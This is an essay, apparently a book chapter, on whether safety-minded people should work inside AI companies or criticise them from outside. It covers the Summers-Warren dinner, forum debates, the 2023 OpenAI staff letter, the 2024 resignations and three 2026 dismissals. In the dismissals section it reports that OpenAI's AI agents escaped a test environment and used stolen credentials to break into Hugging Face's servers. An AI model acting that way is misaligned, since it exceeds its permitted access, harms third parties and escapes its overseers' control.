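In April 2009, Lawrence Summers, President Obama's chief economic adviser, told Elizabeth Warren over dinner the terms of membership that Thomson had worked out by watching. Warren was a Harvard law professor who chaired the panel overseeing the bank bailout, and she was promoting a new agency to protect consumers of financial products. According to her memoir, *A Fighting Chance* (Warren, 2014), Summers said she could be an insider or an outsider. Outsiders can say what they like, but people inside don't listen to them. Insiders get access and a hearing from powerful people, on one condition: "They don't criticize other insiders."

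Summers's rule let her keep her opinions and push her ideas as an insider. But an insider who follows the rule can't say that the main problem with a policy is the people running it, even when that's true. Insiders also have an interest in persuading their critics that nobody listens to outsiders.

In an interview titled *Elizabeth Warren on Why "I'll Never Be an Insider"*, Warren cited the advice as her reason for refusing the role. The interviewer was Bill Moyers, who had once been called "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". Warren had continued to criticise the bailout, and Congress created her consumer agency in 2010. She spent a year inside the administration setting it up, but Obama nominated someone else to run it, and she won a Senate seat in 2012.

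So people did listen to her, which counts against Summers's claim about outsiders. However, she already held an official post when they had dinner, and few outsiders get the chance to interest the president's economic adviser in their ideas. The Senate also gave her a position to criticise from that the president couldn't take away, which Thomson said American officials lacked. Her story is well known partly because it ended so well. Critics who were ignored seldom publish memoirs, so readers of memoirs will tend to overestimate how well outsiders do.

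### Working for a company one fears

People worried about artificial intelligence have argued for years about whether to stay inside the companies building it and try to change them, or leave. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable systems. Some of their employees think such systems could kill or permanently disempower humanity, and took their jobs to make that less likely.

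Joe Carlsmith, who had worked at a large grantmaking organisation, announced in November 2025 that he was joining Anthropic. In a long post explaining his reasons, he also said that the technology such companies were building had a significant chance of destroying humanity's future. According to *The moral critic of the AI industry*, the campaigner Holly Elmore replied with the single word "Sellout".

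*Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, by a researcher about to start on an AI company's safety team, gives access as one reason to join. Employees can study unreleased models and use far more computing power than most outsiders. Their work is also easier to put into practice. An outsider's idea matters only if someone at the company reads it, thinks it good enough to act on, and then uses it. If each step had an even chance, one idea in eight would get through. An employee, by contrast, has a manager whose job includes making the case for the team's work.

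The same researcher also gives evidence for working outside the companies. Most promising approaches to AI safety began outside the companies, which adopted them later. For example, the non-profit Redwood Research pioneered AI control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it is trying to cause harm. Independent evaluators can also say publicly that a company was wrong to release a model, which the company's own staff would find difficult.

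Insiders may also be the first to see a danger. Commenting on Elmore (2025), *Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period. You will be corrupted*, calebp lists whistleblowing to governments among the good reasons to work at an AI company. A whistleblower may lose the access she needs to give a second warning, so she has to decide which danger is serious enough to report. While she waits for a clearer danger, she is in much the same position as Thomson's officials.

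A commenter on Ellen's *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* (about 2024) made an argument like Hirschman's about the declining school. He argued that people in an organisation tend to converge on shared beliefs, so if the worried people leave or never join, those who remain will worry less. He concluded that worried people should even take jobs making the models more capable, since others would do that work about as well and with less concern. He added that colleagues can easily dismiss a safety researcher's fears as part of the job, but will find it harder to dismiss an engineer's.

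Remmelt Ellen, who wrote the post, thinks safety work at these companies does harm on balance. Techniques for making a model follow instructions also make it easier to sell. A visible safety team helps a company recruit idealistic people, lobby politicians and reassure customers, as Thomson and his colleague reassured the Quakers. Managers can also tell researchers to do other work, and researchers who refuse risk dismissal. 80,000 Hours had advertised jobs at these companies. Benjamin, a staff member, replied on its behalf that such jobs could be the best step for some readers, even outside safety teams.

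Ellen also reversed the replaceability argument, saying it would be better if less talented and "sketchy-looking" people took the jobs. They would presumably help the company less, and the public would trust it less. Her argument depends on the replacements being bad at the work, so it fails if they are skilled and careless, like the rival for George the chemist's post.

Elmore accepts that joining made some sense when the companies were small, and in 2016 she favoured putting safety-minded people into OpenAI. She thinks it stopped making sense around the release of ChatGPT in 2022, when the companies had a valuable product and were clearly racing one another. She argues that one new employee cannot now influence a firm of a thousand people, and that "the influence goes entirely the other way". Owen Cotton-Barratt, another participant in the discussion, said this didn't match his impression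 of people who work there, and asked what had led her to her view. Neither offered systematic evidence.

A commenter called Jason asked Elmore what would happen if all the safety-minded staff left and less concerned people replaced them. She expected almost nothing to change at the companies. Someone else asked why, in that case, the companies paid the safety-minded staff so much. Will Aldred suggested that these employees might help a company make money without making it more careful. If he is right, they may have more leverage than they use, since the company would lose money if they left.

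### Speaking from inside

Elmore's main concern is that these jobs keep people quiet. Some have signed confidentiality agreements, some hope to be hired one day, and others defer to friends at the companies. Cotton-Barratt replied that this is a reason for some worried people, but not all, to stay away from the companies, and that experience at one can give someone a better platform later. These positions are compatible, since a movement might want some people inside the companies and others outside.

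In *Safety researchers should take a public stance*, Ishual and Bagiński argue that many worried employees would prefer a ban on artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work) and should say so openly. A safety researcher at Google DeepMind disagreed in the discussion of the piece. He didn't think a ban was politically achievable. He thought that if he called for one in public, either nobody would notice, or people at the company would notice and he would lose influence there. He thought internal memos would do more to change the company's culture. He expected that someone who kept saying such things in interviews would first lose permission to give them, and would risk dismissal only by continuing anyway.

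His main opponent in the discussion, who had written a book in favour of a ban, found this troubling. He argued that politicians look to the companies' researchers for signs of danger and are reassured when the researchers seem calm. If a company won't let them say the race is reckless, he would rather they left and gave that as the reason. He thought even a dozen respected people speaking up at one company would make a difference over time. The DeepMind researcher doubted that more than 50 employees, out of thousands, would ever do it, or that politicians would care, since famous scientists had already said the same.

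An outsider can't easily tell whether the DeepMind researcher was in the effectiveness trap. He kept some opinions out of the newspapers to preserve his influence, as Thomson's colleagues did, but he also had a specific account of what he was using that influence for. Disagreement alone doesn't prove corruption, and he asked readers to remember, before concluding that he had been corrupted, that he might simply disagree with them.

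An Anthropic employee who works on making models more capable gave a more unusual answer. The employee thought a worldwide moratorium would be better than the present course, but that it was probably good for Anthropic in particular to have more influence. The employee would probably quit "for decision theory reasons" if large fractions of the staff at other companies felt the same, but didn't think meaningful numbers of people elsewhere reasoned in a similar way, and so decided to stay. This is a rare case of a real member using the same argument as the statistician, who should resign only if her nine colleagues are likely enough to decide as she does.

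The book's author thought that if every safety researcher resigned together over the race, politicians would take notice. The DeepMind researcher answered that many people do work that a company could call safety research, and most of them wouldn't leave. The company could then tell politicians that its safety work was continuing. In the terms of the exit game, politicians might think safety researchers are easier to replace than they actually are.

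### Safeguards for those who join

Jason proposed several precautions for people who take these jobs anyway. They could live well below their salary and save most of the rest, so that they never need the job to maintain their standard of living. They could make sure that many of their friends work elsewhere. They could publicly name "yellow lines" that would make them seriously consider leaving and "red lines" that would make them leave, and plan in advance how to check whether the company was changing their views. These are versions of the resignation rules discussed earlier, and would raise the chance that a member leaves after bad news. In the example, that chance had to exceed 43 per cent.

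A yellow line is weaker than it sounds, because someone in the effectiveness trap is always seriously considering leaving. Saving part of a salary may not give an employee much independence either, if most of her pay is in company shares. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* notes that staff receive their shares over several years, which encourages them to stay longer than they otherwise would, and that employees of private companies can rarely sell their shares. Suppose an employee has saved $300,000 and will receive shares worth $2 million if she stays another year. She can afford to leave, but she may judge the company more kindly until the year is up.

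Jason thought it possible that no precaution works, and nobody in the discussion gave an example of someone who had set a red line and then acted on it.

### A threat by almost everyone

The best-known threat to leave an AI company was instead meant to reverse its chief executive's dismissal. On 17 November 2023, the board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, resigned the same day, and a few senior researchers followed. On 20 November, employees published a letter saying they might move to Microsoft unless the board reinstated both men and then resigned. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed. Late on 21 November, OpenAI announced that it had agreed on Altman's return.

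Both conditions in the exit game held. The board needed the staff, because it would have controlled very little without them. The threat to leave was credible because Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had promised all of them jobs. That promise worked like a scholarly society's commitment to publish a successor journal, since each signatory could expect a job no matter how many colleagues also left. The employees also acted before most of them had left, which is when an owner is most likely to give way in Cumming's model.

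We don't know how many employees would have gone to Microsoft, and the board was also under heavy pressure from investors. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* credits Altman's survival to employee support, which seems broadly right, but nobody knows what the board would have done if only 200 had signed. The employees also had money at stake, because a planned sale of their shares valued the company at about $86 billion.

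This episode is therefore a poor guide for an employee who wants to slow a company down. The signatories were defending their chief executive, with help from Microsoft, the company's largest investor, against a board whose duty was to the non-profit's mission rather than to shareholders. Staff who wanted to halt a profitable product would have the chief executive and the investors against them, and no company offering to hire them all. The board didn't give in completely, as one of the directors who had dismissed Altman kept his seat and one of the two new directors was Lawrence Summers.

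### Leaving one at a time

In the spring of 2024, many of OpenAI's safety-minded employees, some of them very senior, left separately. Jan Leike, who had co-led a team working on how to control future AI systems much smarter than people, said publicly that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". OpenAI dissolved the team. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* cites these departures as evidence that changing a company from inside is harder than people expect, since even senior staff had tried and given up.

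Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance and forecasting at OpenAI, left in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as AI approached human abilities. OpenAI required departing staff to sign an agreement not to criticise it, or risk losing shares they had already earned. He refused to sign, although he said the shares made up about 85 per cent of his family's net worth. In May, after the news site Vox reported on the agreements, OpenAI dropped the requirement and released former employees from the agreements they had signed, and Kokotajlo kept his shares.

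His refusal helped to change how OpenAI treats people who leave, but there is no sign that it changed how the company trains its models. The new treatment did help later dissenters by making it much less expensive to leave and speak out. In June, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published a letter calling for a right to warn the public about risks. In April 2025, Kokotajlo and several co-authors published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how AI might escape human control. The American vice-president, JD Vance, said the following month that he had read it. Few OpenAI employees could have published such a scenario while working there, though someone who had never worked there might have found fewer readers.

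The book's author who favoured public statements cited Kokotajlo as proof that leaving can make others feel able to say more. The DeepMind researcher doubted that someone who left over a company's rules on interviews would draw as much attention, because people would find those rules much more reasonable. Kokotajlo became famous partly because OpenAI's terms were so harsh and he gave up so much. Most of the people who left that spring made far less impression, so anyone who judges the effect of resigning by the names they remember will overestimate it.

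The reasons people give for leaving or staying may also be unreliable. Someone who resigned because they were tired, had been passed over or had a better offer may sincerely come to remember leaving on principle. People who stayed for the money can make the same mistake and remember staying for the mission. Kokotajlo's stated reason is easier to believe than most because he acted on it even though he expected to lose a great deal.

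### Three dismissals

In October 2026, OpenAI ended its relationship with three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Wall Street Journal first reported this on 1 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures, "breaking the trust essential to our work". It didn't say what they had shared.

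Their account and OpenAI's reply appear in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). In July, a group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI brought in METR, an independent non-profit evaluator, to investigate. Korbak said the company told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was part of his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems possible to monitor and, according to the three researchers' open letter, was careful to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. He believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. OpenAI answered on 9 October that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns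 or speaking out", and that it could not do its work without a high degree of trust.

The two accounts conflict about motive but not necessarily about events. The researchers could have broken a rule on confidential information, and OpenAI could have enforced it more strictly because it disliked what they were doing. Outsiders can't tell whether this happened, because they don't have the messages, the rule, or records of how the company had treated other employees who broke it.

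Advice on whether to leave usually assumes that the member will choose when, but the dismissals show that the leadership can choose for her. In the exit game, the leadership never dismisses anyone. If it could, an official who objected would risk losing her job even if she meant to stay, and objecting would be worth less to anyone without a good offer elsewhere. A dismissed researcher can still speak, as these three did when they wrote to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. They urged the company to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors in, and to preserve the ability to monitor its most advanced models.

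They also feared that the way OpenAI had talked about their dismissals had discouraged others from disagreeing openly. *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* (Dent, 2026) begins with this concern. One reason to take it seriously is that the diplomats in Saigon were still writing cautiously a decade after their colleagues were punished.

At least some people kept talking to journalists. On 24 November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen sources and reported that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest unreleased models could be released safely. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. OpenAI said that new safety requirements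 could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

Summers's rule would forbid talking anonymously to a reporter, which is a way to speak out while staying. It is safer than signing a letter but gives readers less information, because they can't tell how senior the sources are or how many colleagues agree. Two dozen people are a small fraction of the staff of two large companies, and a reporter looking for worried employees will hear less from contented ones. The companies' leaders may not know how many employees would leave over this either, whereas OpenAI's board could count the signatures on the staff letter in November 2023.
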